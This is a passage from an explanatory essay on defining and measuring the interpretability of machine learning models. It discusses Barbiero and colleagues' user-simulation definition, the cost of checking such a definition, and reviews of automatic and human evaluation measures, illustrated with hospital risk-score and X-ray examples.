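For the invented hospital's two-split tree, the translation turns "30 or more breaths a minute" into "fast breathing", "65 or more" into "older", and predictions of 45, 30 and 15 per cent into "high", "medium" and "low". A nurse has learned that fast breathing means high risk, and that otherwise older patients have medium risk and younger ones low risk. For patient A, the tree predicts 45 per cent, which translates as "high". The nurse hears "fast breathing, older" and also concludes "high". Because the nurse's conclusion matches the translated prediction for every patient, the tree is interpretable to the nurse.

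Under this definition, interpretability depends on the user and comes in degrees. Barbiero and colleagues call a model partially interpretable if the two routes agree only for some inputs. They also accept that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a user who can follow it.

A bad translation could make the test trivial to pass. If it turned every prediction into "some risk", a nurse who always answered "some risk" would pass. Barbiero and colleagues therefore require a sound translation, in which the old and new words apply to exactly the same cases. Translating "red" into the Latin "rubrum" is sound, but translating it into "unum", which means "one", is not.

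Even a sound translation may not be the right one. Suppose a model raises an alarm when an X-ray shows either fluid around the lungs or lung collapse, but not both. If someone swaps the names of the two concepts, a user will still predict every alarm correctly. Barbiero and colleagues recognise this type of problem and say that choosing the right translation takes extra information. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that nobody can tell whether a language model separates sentiment from topic without cases in which only one of them changes. An X-ray that shows fluid but no collapse would reveal the swapped names.

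### The cost of checking

The definition requires agreement on every possible input, and the number of possible inputs grows very quickly with the size of the input. An image of 100 pixels, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is too many for anyone to check.

Barbiero and colleagues reduce the number of cases a user must check by inserting concepts between the image and the prediction. If ten yes-or-no concepts contain everything in the image that matters for the prediction, there are only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, cases. Breaking the calculation into smaller steps can reduce this further. If the model combines the ten concepts two at a time, it needs nine steps with four cases each, or 36 cases in total. This works only if the task divides up that way and the user understands the result of each step.

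These savings apply to the second stage, from concepts to prediction. Someone still has to check that the first stage, from pixels to concepts, recognises the concepts correctly. The network that inferred black wings from a crow's beak would pass even a perfect check of the second stage. In practice, people would test the first stage on a sample of images, which gives evidence that it works but doesn't guarantee it.

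Explaining a black box with a simpler model adds another check, because the simpler model has to match the black box after translation and the user has to agree with the simpler model. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that such methods complicate interpretability.

### Where the differences go

The definition captures simulatability well, because it is based on whether a user can work out the model's output. It also gives some of the other properties a clear role. Parsimony reduces the number of cases to check. The translation brings in the field's vocabulary. Descriptive accuracy means that the user's account of the model matches what the model does.

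The definition leaves out predictive accuracy, since a user can perfectly predict a model that is wrong about every patient. Räz would welcome this. The definition also leaves out stability, but stability can usefully be expressed in its terms as whether the old translation and the user's old reasoning still give the right answers after retraining.

The hospital's risk score has two versions, one using age and breathing rate and the other using their sum, u, and difference, v. A doctor who knows the first version can also pass the test for the second by working out that age is (u + v)/2 and breathing rate is (u − v)/2. Both versions are therefore interpretable to this doctor and differ only in the extra work of translation, which the definition does not count. The definition formalises an earlier proposal that users should be able to predict a method's results "correctly and efficiently",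 but it requires only correctness, so a person who took eleven hours to calculate a network's prediction would still pass.

Partly interpretable models are similarly hard to compare. A nurse might correctly predict one model's output for all patients under 65 and another's for all patients over 65. Which model is more interpretable depends on whether people count possible inputs, actual patients or the patients at greatest risk.

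In a later paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) revise the definition. They now call a user's ability to predict the model's outputs "essential (but not enough)", because it does not show that the user understands how the model works inside. They add three conditions. The model must discard information it does not need for the task, its concepts must mean the same as the user's, and it must belong to a class of models that the user can reason about. A user who can reason only about weighted sums, for example, would need a linear model. They treat sparsity and modularity as ways to meet the first condition, not as basic properties.

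The concept can have four conditions and still be coherent, just as "square" is a single concept that requires both equal sides and equal angles. But Barbiero and colleagues want to measure how well a model meets each condition, and two imperfect models may fall short in different ways. One might use concepts that only roughly match the doctors' own, while the other uses concepts that match exactly but combines them in a way that few doctors can follow. A hospital choosing between them is again comparing profiles, now with four entries.

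### What automatic measures leave to people

A profile can contain only what someone has measured, and most available measures are automatic. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups of similar methods. They classified each group by the type of explanation it applies to, the context the evaluation needs, and which of seven qualities it assesses: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency.

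Parsimony is on this list under the same name, fidelity corresponds to descriptive accuracy, and continuity and consistency are forms of stability. The list omits the accuracy of the model's predictions because the review covers explanations of black boxes. The review excludes directly interpretable models, although many of the measures would also work for them.

Other reviews divide the subject differently. Dembinsky and colleagues compare their review with 30 earlier ones, some of which use two or three qualities and two of which use twelve. Most of the lists include fidelity or something close to it, and many include some form of stability or simplicity. This agreement suggests that these distinctions are useful, but there is no reason to think that five, seven or twelve is the correct number.

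Automatic measures are easy to run and repeat, but Dembinsky and colleagues regard tests with people as the gold standard for judging whether an explanation helps anyone. This includes judging whether a particular nurse can simulate a model and whether an explanation is relevant to a particular decision. A program can check whether an explanation matches an expert's annotations, but a match doesn't show that the expert makes better decisions with it.

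People are poor judges of fidelity. Suppose a network classifies a picture of a dog, and a heat map indicates that it relied on the grass. The network may rely on the grass, or the method that produced the map may be faulty, and a viewer cannot tell which. A sensible-looking map can also come from a faulty method applied to a faulty network. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore want researchers to test fidelity automatically, test comprehensibility with people, and keep the two results separate.

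Sankaran proposes running tests like Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels in sequence, modelled on the development of new medical treatments. Only methods that passed automatic tests, including some on artificial data with known answers, would go on to experiments with people. His comparison of six models reached only the first stage.
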